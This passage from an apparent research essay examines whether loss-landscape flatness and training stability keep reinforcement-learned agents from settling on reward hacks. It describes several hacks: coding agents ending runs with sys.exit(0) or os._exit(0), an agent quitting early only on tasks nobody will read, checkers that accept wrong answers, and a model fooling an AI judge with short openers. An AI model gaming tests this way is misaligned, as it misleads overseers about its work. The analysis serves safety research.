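Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0, and the other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂². At (1, 1) the largest eigenvalue is 2, and at (10, 0.1) it is 100.01.

With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, so only (1, 1) is stable. If training starts slightly off this point, at (1, 1.01), the error w₁w₂ − 1 shrinks from 0.01 to 0.008 and then to 0.0064. If it starts at (10, 0.101), the error is also 0.01, but then becomes −0.09, 0.81, −7.28 and 62.3. The next step makes w₁ negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 for the training example, every slope is 0, and the network is stuck with a loss of 0.5.

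The gradient penalty also differs between the two settings. In this example it equals (η/4)(w₁² + w₂²) times the squared error, so for the same error it is 50 times as large near (10, 0.1) as near (1, 1). We can calculate its effect on the route exactly. Gradient flow never changes w₁² − w₂², which measures the imbalance in size between the two weights. A step of gradient descent with an error of r multiplies this imbalance by (1 − η²r²). With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1, it shrinks by 1% per step, even though an unbalanced pair of weights can compute anything a balanced pair can. Barrett and Dherin ran the same model without the ReLU and found that larger learning rates led to minima with smaller weights, which are flatter in this model.

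The same trick works in larger networks. Multiplying all the weights in the first layer of a ReLU network by α and dividing those in the second layer by α leaves the output unchanged for every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with some curvature, a suitable α makes the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, and that a similar choice produces a high worst-case loss within a small ball. Volume is no better as a measure, because the region of nearly constant loss around every minimum is infinitely large. Language models allow similar changes. The attention layers of a transformer multiply two sets of numbers called queries and keys, so doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys usually has no effect on the output.

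Dinh and colleagues used this result to argue that flatness alone cannot explain generalization. It also weakens the claim that networks that carry out exploits must be at sharp points. If a coding agent quits early 90% of the time, rescaling its layers changes neither the probability of any program nor the expected return, but it may change whether the agent's weights are stable under training. Sharpness therefore depends on the particular weights and cannot be inferred from the behavior.

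An optimist could reasonably reply that training will find the flattest version of each function, and that some functions have no flat version. If the target in the example is c instead of 1, the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is still w₁² + w₂², which is at least 2c because the product of the weights is c. With a learning rate of 0.1, a network with a target above 10 therefore has no stable minimum. So the limit can rule out whole functions as well as particular weight settings. Which functions it rules out depends on how flatness in the weights relates to smoothness in the inputs.

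### Training that seeks flatness on purpose

Some developers don't rely on implicit effects and make flatness part of the objective. The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced. It looks for the weights with the lowest worst-case loss in their neighborhood:

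minimize over θ: max of L(θ + d) for ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

In practice, the algorithm approximates the nearby point with the highest loss by moving the weights a distance ρ along the gradient. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights.

Where the slope is not zero, SAM's objective is about L + ρ‖∇L‖, and the second term resembles the implicit penalty of gradient descent. At a minimum, the implicit penalty vanishes, but SAM's objective still contains a term of about ½λ_max ρ². With ρ = 0.05, this term is 0.0025 at (1, 1) in the two-weight example and 0.125 at (10, 0.1). An exact version of SAM would therefore favor (1, 1) even if training began exactly at (10, 0.1).

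SAM improved generalization on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks. It also made training about as robust to wrong labels as methods designed for that purpose. But flatness may not be the whole reason. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that for two-layer networks, flatness provably implies generalization in some settings, while in others some of the flattest networks fail to generalize. In some of those other settings, algorithms that minimize sharpness also fail to generalize. In the rest, they still find networks that generalize, so something besides low sharpness must be helping.

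### Whether SGD seeks flatness

Small batches and large learning rates keep sharpness down, yet sharpness often rises during training. These results seem to conflict partly because whether sharpness rises or falls depends on where it starts. If every run ended at a sharpness of 50, training would appear to favor sharpness in runs that began at 10 and flatness in runs that began at 200.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* removes this problem by using a model whose final sharpness can be calculated exactly. The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row without any ReLUs. The labels come from a fixed linear rule plus random noise, and the loss is the squared error. As in the two-weight example, there are infinitely many equally good minima, some of them arbitrarily sharp. At small learning rates, SGD ends at the minima with the smallest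 gradient fluctuation, the same quantity that Smith and colleagues' formula penalizes. These minima all have the same sharpness, so the final sharpness doesn't depend on the initial weights.

Whether this is the lowest possible sharpness depends on the labels. SGD selects the flattest minimum only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every output dimension and uncorrelated between them. The reason is that sharpness and fluctuation weight the outputs differently. Near a good minimum, sharpness is roughly the sum of each output's squared sensitivity to the weights, with all outputs counting equally. Fluctuation counts each output in proportion to the noise in its labels. Suppose a network has two outputs with noise variances of 1 and 100, and two equally good minima:

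| | Squared sensitivity of the two outputs | Sharpness | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum A | 5 and 5 | 10 | 505 |
| Minimum B | 30 and 2 | 32 | 230 |

SGD would favor B, which is three times as sharp, because B is less sensitive where the labels are noisy. For a very deep linear network with two outputs, where the noise on one has ten times the standard deviation of the noise on the other, the calculation gives a final sharpness about ten times the minimum. Earlier theories of how label noise leads to flat minima considered only a single output, where the noise cannot be uneven, so they don't contradict this result.

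The same pattern appeared in experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks, recurrent networks and transformers. In the linear networks, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, which supports the explanation based on batch noise. The paper plausibly but tentatively suggests that this is why transformers become sharper during training, since words like "the" are often easy to predict and nouns and verbs are much harder. The theory covers small learning rates and does not account for the edge of stability. The paper acknowledges that very large learning rates might strongly suppress the preference for sharpness.

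The result means that SGD's preference for flatness is a side effect that depends on the data, and that some data can reverse it. Anyone who relies on this preference in a particular system would have to check that system's gradients.

### Curvature in large language models

Until recently, most direct measurements came from small networks, because estimating eigenvalues takes a lot of compute at scale. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead use critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. It takes less compute, requiring fewer than ten evaluations of the loss, and tracks the usual measure of sharpness fairly well.

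They applied it to saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose throughout pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion tokens. The learning rate was falling for most of that time, which raises the stability limit, so the rise fits what Cohen and colleagues saw after cutting the learning rate. For Adam with weight decay, a small shrinkage of the weights at every step, Kalra and colleagues derive the limit

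(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of the weight decay and β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. With a typical β₁ of 0.9, the last factor is 19. The limit applies to the curvature after rescaling each weight by Adam's own step size for it, so one cannot compare it directly with the limit for gradient descent.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions of negative curvature, and simulated training at various learning rates. They counted a model as at the edge of stability if the simulated weights stayed close at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one. Many checkpoints were at the edge, but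 training left it when the learning rate became small enough, and with batches below a certain size, training was not at the edge after the early phase.

Their measurements also show that these models were, strictly speaking, near saddles rather than minima. Throughout pre-training, the loss curved downward in some directions, though less than a tenth as strongly as it curved upward in the steepest one. Training could also continue past the stability limit. When the peak learning rate was excessive, the estimated stable rate was on average only about a tenth of the actual rate, and training continued but ended with a higher loss.

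Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, so the limit on sharpness is loosest when they stop. A finished model can therefore be sharper than the peak learning rate would have allowed. It is also unclear how well sharpness predicts a model's quality. Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence on flatness and generalization as mixed, with flatter solutions doing better in some settings and worse in others.

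Sharpness also depends on the loss being measured. Kalra and colleagues computed updates from a mixture of mathematical and general text and measured how far the model could move along them before its loss on other data rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the general pre-training loss was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. A direction can therefore be safe for one objective and harmful for another. If training optimizes a proxy reward, the stability limit constrains the curvature of the proxy's expected return but not that of the true return.

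### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Most of these results come from supervised learning, where a network learns to match given labels, and some depend on features specific to that setting.

| Result | What it penalizes or limits | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dherin | Squared gradient of the loss | A smooth loss, full-batch gradients, moderate steps |
| Smith and colleagues | Spread of the gradients between batches | A fixed training set, each example once per epoch, small steps |
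| Cohen and colleagues | Largest eigenvalue | Full-batch gradients; the experiments use a fixed training set |
| Wu and colleagues | Frobenius norm of the Hessian | A fixed training set, squared loss, weights that reach zero loss |
| *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* | Fluctuation of the gradients | Squared loss, labels from a fixed rule plus noise, small steps |

Reinforcement learning has neither a fixed training set nor a squared loss. A coding agent learns from programs it has just written, and these change whenever its policy changes. Training therefore has no epoch in which each example comes up once, so Smith and colleagues' averaging over batch orders doesn't apply directly.

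The bound of Wu and colleagues is even harder to transfer, because it requires noise that grows in proportion to the loss. The policy-gradient method described earlier subtracts the average reward of the attempts at a task from each attempt's reward. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, each gets a weight of zero and the noise from that task disappears, although the agent is doing as well as possible in the first case and as badly as possible in the second. The argument that noise drives training out of sharp minima would therefore need a new proof for this method. Wang and colleagues' simplified model of RLVR is a start, since it connects sampling noise with the curvature of the expected return.

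The calculations for exact gradients carry over more easily because they need only a smooth function. With −J in place of L, the gradient penalty becomes (η/4)‖∇J‖², and a maximum of J is stable only if the learning rate times the strongest downward curvature there is below 2. But this limit may be too loose to matter, because developers commonly fine-tune language models at much lower learning rates than they use in pre-training. With β₁ = 0.9 and negligible weight decay, Kalra and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 127,000 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and 38 million at 10⁻⁶.

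## From flat weights to functions that are smooth in their inputs

At a stable minimum, the learning rate limits how strongly the loss can curve as the weights change. In small networks, this also limits how abruptly the output can bend as the input changes. This link is the best theoretical support for the version of the optimistic argument in which "sharp" means sharp in inputs, because it is about what the network does and holds even when the layers are rescaled.

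### Stable networks with one input

Consider a ReLU network with one number as input, one hidden layer and one number as output:

f(x) = Σ vᵢ · ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ) + c

Each term of the sum is a neuron, which outputs zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. The graph of f therefore consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and at the kink from neuron i the slope changes by |vᵢwᵢ|. In 2021, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, studied networks of this kind that fit every training example exactly under squared loss. They proved that if SGD with learning rate η can stay near such a minimum, then

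∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The second derivative f″ is zero along the straight pieces, so the left side is the sum of the slope changes at the kinks, each multiplied by the weight g there. The right side is 9.5 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.5 for a learning rate of 1, so larger learning rates require smoother functions. The theorem assumes that no kink falls on a training example, and a second theorem adds a correction term for when one does.

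The weight g depends only on where the training inputs lie. For a neuron that is active to the right of x, let p be the share of training inputs to the right of x, m their average distance from x and μ their average position. Then

g₊(x) = p² · m · √(1 + μ²)

A matching formula for the inputs to the left gives g₋, and g is the smaller of the two. The function g is largest near the middle of the data, shrinks towards the outermost examples and is zero beyond them. This is mainly because of the factor p², which is 0.25 for a neuron that is active on half of the examples and 0.0001 for one that is active on 1% of them.

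For example, suppose the training inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, all with a target of 0, and the network outputs 0 everywhere except for a triangular bump of height 1. Such a bump is a one-dimensional picture of an exploit that appears only in a small range of situations. The inequality gives the narrowest base the bump can have in a stable network:

| Peak of the bump | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
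| 0, in the middle of the data | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 2, between the last two inputs | 0.17 | 0.016 |
| 5, beyond all the data | no limit | no limit |

The experiments fit the theory. In one, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the learning rate when training had nearly reached a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum, where the function was smoother. In another, they trained from the same initial weights with several learning rates. The largest rate gave a function that was flat in the middle of the data but bent sharply outside it.

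### Why stability limits the kinks

The Hessian of a squared loss normally has two parts, one of which contains the network's errors as a factor. When the network fits every example, that part vanishes and leaves

H = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ

where ∇f(xⱼ) lists how fast the output on example j changes with each weight. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least the squared length of the average of ∇f(xⱼ) over all the examples.

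Now take one neuron with incoming weight w, outgoing weight v and a share p of the examples on its active side. Its average derivative with respect to v has size p|w|m, and its average derivatives with respect to w and b together have length p|v|√(1 + μ²). Rescaling can shrink one of these only by enlarging the other. Because a² + b² is never less than 2ab, their squares add up to at least 2|vw| p² m √(1 + μ²), which is twice the slope change multiplied by g₊. Summing over the neurons, and adding 1 for the output bias c, gives

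1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ λ_max ≤ 2/η

where the last step is the stability limit. The inequality above follows by rearranging.

The lower bound applies to every set of weights that computes f, including the flattest. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling therefore can't flatten the minimum of a very kinked function, although it can sharpen the minimum of a smooth one. The optimist is right that, for these networks, some functions have no flat version. But the bound is weak at the edge of the data, where a neuron can be off for nearly every example. Changing that neuron's weights barely affects the training loss, so its kink can be large without making the minimum sharp.

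### More inputs and more layers

With many inputs, a neuron switches on along a flat boundary that divides the input space in two, such as a line in a plane. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the result to this case by replacing the second derivative with the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives along each input:

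∫ |Δf(x)| ρ(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The weight ρ again depends only on the training inputs. It can be negative at some points, but its total along a boundary, which plays the role of g, is never negative. In an experiment with 512 images of handwritten zeros and ones, larger learning rates led to flatter minima and smoother functions that classified new images more accurately.

Extra layers can remove the restriction. Nacson and colleagues studied a pyramid-shaped function of two or more inputs that equals 1 at the origin and falls to 0 in every direction. If the training inputs surround the pyramid, stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate it arbitrarily well at any fixed learning rate. A network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly, and gradient descent converged to that network in a demonstration. An exploit specific to one kind of situation would need an isolated peak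 like this one, and language models have dozens of layers.

A different link between weights and inputs does extend to deep networks. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) start from the fact that the first layer multiplies inputs by weights. In the product wx, raising x by 1% has the same effect as raising w by 1%. A network that tolerates small changes to its weights must therefore also tolerate some changes to its inputs, and they show that flat minima limit the slope of the output with respect to the input.

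Nacson and colleagues point out that the resulting bound for deep networks depends on the size of the first layer's weights, which can be large. For example, if w = 100 and x = 1, moving x by 0.01 has the same effect as moving w by 1. Flatness within a radius of 0.05 around the weights then implies nothing about the effect of moving x by 0.01.

### Rare inputs in high dimensions

The weak region near the edge of the data, where g is small, grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) considers training inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a boundary at distance t from the center, g is roughly proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). Halfway to the edge, g is 1/8 of its central value in one dimension and 1/4,096 in ten.

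High-dimensional space also has so many directions that a neuron can easily be active on only a few examples. Such a neuron can have large weights without adding much to the sharpness. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering and observed it when they trained a network on 512 noisy examples with ten inputs each. With a learning rate of 0.9, training ended in a flat region, but each neuron was active on at most 10% of the examples and the mean squared error was about 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, all the neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055. They also proved that stable networks generalize given enough data, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

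The arrangement of the data can strengthen or weaken the guarantee. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee improves greatly if the inputs lie in a few low-dimensional balls inside the larger space, because it then depends on the dimension of the balls. If the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a boundary can separate any single example from all the others, and some networks fit every example perfectly while remaining stable. With 1,000 examples, a neuron that is active on only one of them has a p² of one in a million.

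For a coding agent, then, the strength of any such guarantee would depend on how its tasks are arranged in the network's input space. The guarantee can still hold with many input dimensions if the tasks vary in only a few ways, but exceptions are possible if the tasks are easy to isolate from each other.

### Confident outputs flatten the loss

All of these theorems about kinks use squared loss, while language models use cross-entropy. When there are only two possible answers, cross-entropy is the logistic loss

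log(1 + e^(−yf))

where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f is the log-odds that the network gives to +1. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that networks trained with this loss can be arbitrarily flat and still fit noise.

The reason is that each example's contribution to the Hessian is multiplied by the curvature of the loss with respect to f, which equals q(1 − q) if q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided, 0.0066 when the log-odds favor the correct label by 5, and 0.000045 when they favor it by 10. With squared loss, it is always 1. A confident, correct answer therefore makes the loss flat around the weights, even if the function changes sharply between neighboring inputs.

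Qiao and Wang's construction uses n evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all, including random ones. The network outputs +γ or −γ to match each label, and the largest eigenvalue is at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For 100 examples, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20. Doubling γ makes the function change twice as much between examples with different labels, but the exponential reduces the expression by more than the steeper slopes increase it.

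Gradient descent can find such solutions. When Qiao and Wang trained a network with 20 neurons on ten examples with coin-flip labels, it fit all ten, and the largest eigenvalue fell towards zero instead of hovering around 2/η. With 80 to 400 examples and random initial weights, training settled on moderate functions, which were smoother at larger learning rates. But a network that started out correct and confident on 80 noisy examples slowly became more confident.

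Some of the guarantee survives, because flatness still limits the kinks between the leftmost and rightmost examples on which the network is uncertain. This limit loosens exponentially as the definition of "uncertain" expands to include more confident answers. Qiao and Wang conclude that training can meet the stability limit by making the function either smoother or more confident. Only a smoother function would help the optimist. A policy that chooses an exploit with near certainty can flatten the expected return in a similar way, as discussed below.

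### Adversarial examples

Ordinary classifiers are also sensitive to adversarial examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that an attacker can find these examples with the same calculus used to train the network, by slightly changing a photo's pixels to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it.

This sensitivity is compatible with the theorems about kinks, which limit how much the slope changes but not how steep it is. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel color image by +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Its second derivatives are all zero, so it is perfectly smooth by the theorems' measure. Yet shifting every number by 0.01 in the most harmful direction changes the output by about 15, which is enough to move a probability from 0.0006 to 0.9994.

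There is also evidence that some of this sensitivity improves accuracy. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial examples and found that it did well on ordinary images. This suggests that classifiers learn real but fragile patterns that people don't notice. If such a pattern lowers the training loss, a classifier may still learn it despite a weak preference for smoothness.

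Another experiment in the post shows the risk of relying on tests. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 10 million random points, but its decision boundary was wrong along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points outside that sample. Similarly, a very large random sample of tasks could miss an agent's exploit that a deliberate search could find.

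Adversarial training reduces the problem by altering each training input within a small radius to make the loss as high as possible, then training on the result. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) compares many models trained this way and reports a correlation of 0.85 between flatness and robustness on new data. The paper measures the flatness of the robust loss, which already includes the altered inputs. The correlation is good evidence that flatness helps robustness carry over to new data once robustness is part of the objective, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes models robust.

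### A smooth policy can follow a narrow exploit

Input smoothness depends on how an agent's probabilities change with the task, while the narrowness of an exploit depends on how the reward changes with the behavior, and neither property determines the other.

For example, suppose a coding agent answers every task with sys.exit(0). Its policy is a constant function of the task, so it is as smooth as a function can be and has no kinks. In the settings of the theorems, it would satisfy the inequality at any learning rate up to 2. But the exploit is narrow among behaviors. An honest agent has to write a different program when "ascending" in the task changes to "descending". So a preference for input smoothness gives no reason to expect the honest agent, and could favor the exploit.

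The log-odds of quitting early are constant across tasks for both agents, say +5 for the agent that always quits and −5 for the honest one, so smoothness favors neither agent on that output. But the honest agent also needs many other outputs that vary with the task, which the agent that always quits doesn't need.

Input smoothness matters more when an exploit requires precise timing. Suppose a glitch in a game works only if the agent jumps when its distance from a wall is between 0.48 and 0.52. To raise the log-odds of jumping from −5 to +5 and back within that range, a network with one input needs slope changes that add up to 2,000. Where g is about 1, the inequality for squared loss would rule this out at learning rates above roughly 0.0005. But at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the limit is about a million, far above 2,000, so the inequality would not rule out the glitch at the small learning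 rates common in fine-tuning.

The theorems offer the least protection against an exploit with a rare, recognizable trigger. For example, an agent might quit early only on the 1% of tasks where nobody will read its code. If a particular phrase marks those tasks, a single neuron that is active only on them could trigger the behavior. That neuron's p² would be 0.0001, so its kink would count 2,500 times less than that of a neuron active on half the tasks, if the other factors in g are equal.

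The protection is better if the unread tasks closely resemble common ones. A smooth network has to treat both kinds of task alike, so the average reward over both determines which behavior training reinforces. Suppose honest programs pass 60% of the time, while quitting early earns 1 on unread tasks and 0 on the others. Quitting early on every task earns more than honesty only if more than 60% of tasks are unread. If only 1% are unread, the agent earns far more by being honest on every task, provided the network is too smooth to tell the tasks apart.

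## Narrow optima in reward over behaviors

A network can be smooth in its inputs and still quit early on every task, so an optimist might instead argue that the exploit is too narrow for training to settle on. "Narrow" can mean at least three things. An exploit is rare if few behaviors score as high, steep if similar behaviors score much lower, and fragile if a small mistake in carrying it out loses most of the reward.

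### Rare, steep and fragile

None of the three can be read off the reward function alone. Rarity needs a reference distribution μ, which gives every behavior a probability before any search for reward begins. The share of behaviors that earn at least t is

Σ μ(b), over all b with r(b) ≥ t

Steepness needs a distance between behaviors. Within a chosen radius ε, the steepness of b is the largest drop in reward:

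max of r(b) − r(b′), over all b′ within ε of b

Fragility needs a model of errors, q(b′|b), which is the probability that an agent that sets out to do b ends up doing b′. The expected cost of errors is

r(b) − Σ q(b′|b) r(b′)

A behavior can be steep, meaning that reward drops sharply for similar behaviors, without being fragile. For example, if sys.exit(0) earns reward and sys.exit(1) earns none, the difference doesn't reduce the agent's reward as long as it never types 1 by mistake.

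For comparison, a correct proof that two odd numbers have an even sum writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and adds them to get 2(a + b + 1). A strict proof checker scores a proof 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise.

| | Early exit | Correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rare? | 1% of the starting model's attempts in the opening example | Common for an easy theorem, rare for a hard one |
| Steep? | Yes if distance counts changed characters, no if it compares effects | Yes if distance counts changed characters, and also if it compares ideas |
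| Fragile? | One short line has to be right | Every step has to be right |

If 1% of attempts exit early, a sample of 100 includes at least one early exit 63% of the time. Correct programs are far more common in that example, at 30%, but early exits are more common under a different reference distribution. Suppose someone presses random keys on a keyboard with 95 printable characters. Any program whose first line starts with exit(0)# quits early, because Python ignores the rest of the line after the #. The chance of typing those eight characters is about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁵. The chance of typing a particular correct program of 100 characters is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹⁷, and even with 10²⁴ equally good variants, a correct program would be much rarer than the exploit.

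Developers can also make an exploit more or less rare without changing the tests. In one condition, Jose and Stastny first trained their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. During later reinforcement learning, nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, and the model learned to hack faster and more reliably than it did without the documents. They attribute this to the documents' favorable tone and the factual information they contained about the tricks.

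### Steepness depends on the distance

Edit distance is the number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. There are 1,034 ways to replace a single character of sys.exit(0) with another printable one, and fewer than 20 leave the trick working, such as replacing the dot with a semicolon, which makes Python run its built-in exit(0). So reward falls very steeply around the early exit by this measure. But os._exit(0), which *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* also classes as a reward hack, is only three edits away and ends the process with the same exit code.

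If distance instead depends on when each program stops and which exit code it returns, the two working exits are practically the same behavior. Differently written programs that all earn 1 then cluster around the early exit, so reward no longer drops steeply near the exploit.

It is harder to find a distance that makes the proof a broad optimum. Changing the last 1 in 2(a + b + 1) to a 2 makes the checker reject the proof, while renaming a and b throughout takes several edits and leaves it valid. A distance that compares ideas puts the mistyped proof right next to the correct one, but the strict checker still gives it 0. By that measure, reward falls more steeply around the proof than around the exploit.

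The reward around any behavior looks flat if two behaviors count as similar only when they earn the same reward. Anyone who claims that exploits are steep therefore has to choose the distance measure between behaviors before looking at the rewards, and justify the choice.

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* treats policies as similar if they give tokens similar probabilities, and treats a large rise in reward from a small change in those probabilities as a sign of a possible exploit. Its reason is that fluent, relevant writing depends on the whole pattern of token probabilities, so producing a few particular tokens more often shouldn't improve it radically. This is plausible for essays, but much less so for tasks where a single token can decide whether the answer is right.

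### Right answers are narrow too

The sum 348 + 279 has one right answer, 627. All 27 ways of changing one of its digits give a wrong answer, and 899 of the 900 three-digit numbers earn no reward. The right answer is what everyone wants, even though it is rare among three-digit numbers and the reward drops to zero after a single-digit edit.

An exploit on the same task can be broad. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained language models on mathematics problems with a checker that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. For the sum above, 999 of the whole numbers from −999 to 999 would exploit this checker and one would be correct. In one of their coding environments, any program containing the keyword "else" passed, so almost any edit that keeps the keyword preserves the reward.

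The researchers planted these loopholes, but similar ones arise by accident. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a second language model judged the answers. The model in training degenerated into writing only short openers, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judge consistently rewarded these, and even a single colon could earn a reward.

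So narrowness alone does not separate exploits from good work. On the arithmetic task, a training method that avoided narrow peaks would move away from 627 and towards the negative numbers. Ackermann and colleagues' case for gradient regularization also assumes that the true reward is smooth, and arithmetic violates that assumption.

### Plans that fail under small errors

A commenter on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* tried to explain the intuition behind it with a maths test. A student who works honestly scores 80%, or 60% when drunk or tired. A student who cheats scores 100%, but when impaired is likely to be caught and disqualified, scoring 0%. If the student is impaired with probability p, honesty averages 80 − 20p and cheating averages 100 − 100p, so cheating scores higher only if p is below 0.25. The commenter added that a student who far outclasses the teacher could make a mistake while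 cheating and still get away with it, so cheating would no longer be a sharp optimum.

The post's author asked why ability should matter, since the differences between the reward and the true objective have the same geometry whoever takes the test. A more intelligent agent might reach sophisticated policies on broad optima, but those optima existed all along. The author therefore took the objection as rejecting the link between reward hacking and sharpness.

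The commenter replied with the earlier carrier-landing example, with +100 for a good landing, −1,000 for a crash and 0 for ejecting. At these values, a landing is worth attempting only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time. A pilot who needs ten seconds to react cannot correct a mistake in the last ten seconds, but one who reacts in a tenth of a second can. The commenter didn't see this as rejecting the heuristic. Faster reactions change the topology, and an agent that searches more policies is more likely to find a blunt exploit even if 99% of exploits are sharp.

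The author and the commenter disagree because they use one word for both steepness and fragility. The author is right that steepness doesn't depend on the agent's skill, as long as the distance stays fixed, because steepness compares finished behaviors. Fragility also depends on what the agent does after a slip, so skill does reduce it, as the commenter says. A coding agent that mistypes the exit code, sees the run fail and corrects the digit loses almost nothing. Any protection from fragility will therefore weaken as agents get better at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

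The maths test also assumes that a failed attempt to cheat scores lower than a failed honest attempt. If a grader gives 0 to both, the length of the plan matters more. Suppose each character has an independent 1% chance of a fatal slip. Then the 11 characters of `sys.exit(0)` come out right about 90% of the time, and an honest 300-character program about 5%.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues impaired models by cutting off their written reasoning at various points and making them answer immediately, then measured the average reward at each cutoff. Some of the models had learned to use a loophole, such as a correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. These models could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models trained without loopholes needed nearly all of theirs. This impairment therefore hurt the models trained without loopholes more, which is the opposite of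 the result in the maths test.

They also made the loophole harder to use by replacing a hint such as 12 with a small calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The more steps the calculation took, the longer the model needed to learn the exploit, but its reward eventually came close to 1 at every level of difficulty. These loopholes were simple, and the environments didn't penalize clumsy attempts, so the results don't rule out that some exploits are as fragile as the maths test suggests.

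### Expected return is linear in the distribution over behaviors

In the behavior landscape, expected return has no curvature as a function of the probabilities of behaviors. It is the sum of those probabilities times fixed rewards, so it is linear in them. In the opening example, an agent that flips a fair coin before each task and uses the old policy (0.31) on heads and the new one (0.95) on tails gets 0.63 on average, exactly halfway. A biased coin gives another point on the straight line between these two returns, however narrow the early exit is.

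The result extends to tasks with many steps. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The expected return is again a sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by a fixed reward. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from policies that never randomize. Because the expected return is linear in the frequencies, it always reaches its maximum at a corner.

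Reward hacking can occur on such a landscape even though it has no curvature. Karwowski and colleagues optimized policies for imperfect proxies in grid worlds and other small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. In their geometric explanation, optimization pushes the policy along the flat faces towards the corner that is best for the proxy, and when the policy changes direction at an edge, the true return can start to fall.

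Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, point out that the return is linear in the frequencies but not in the policy's probabilities of each action in each state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) also gives an example in which the return is not concave. To see why, suppose an agent must make two correct choices in a row and gets them right with independent probabilities x and y, so that J = xy. Halfway between always failing both and always getting both right, x and y are 0.5 and J is 0.25. If the agent instead flips one coin and then follows one of the two policies throughout, J is 0.5.

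The choice of parameters also affects curvature. In the earlier one-weight example, where J(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the curvature at w = 2 is about −0.08. If the network computed w as ten times another weight v, the curvature with respect to v at the same point would be about −8. Quitting with 0 still earns 1 and quitting with 1 still earns nothing, so the difference comes entirely from how the network represents the policy.

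A distance between policies also gives the space a geometry, but again one has to choose the distance. Müller and Montúfar stress that the objective does not determine this choice. They compare two established methods that limit how far each update moves the policy. Kakade's method compares the action probabilities in each state and weights the states by how often the policy visits them. The method of Morimura and colleagues instead compares how often each state-action pair occurs.

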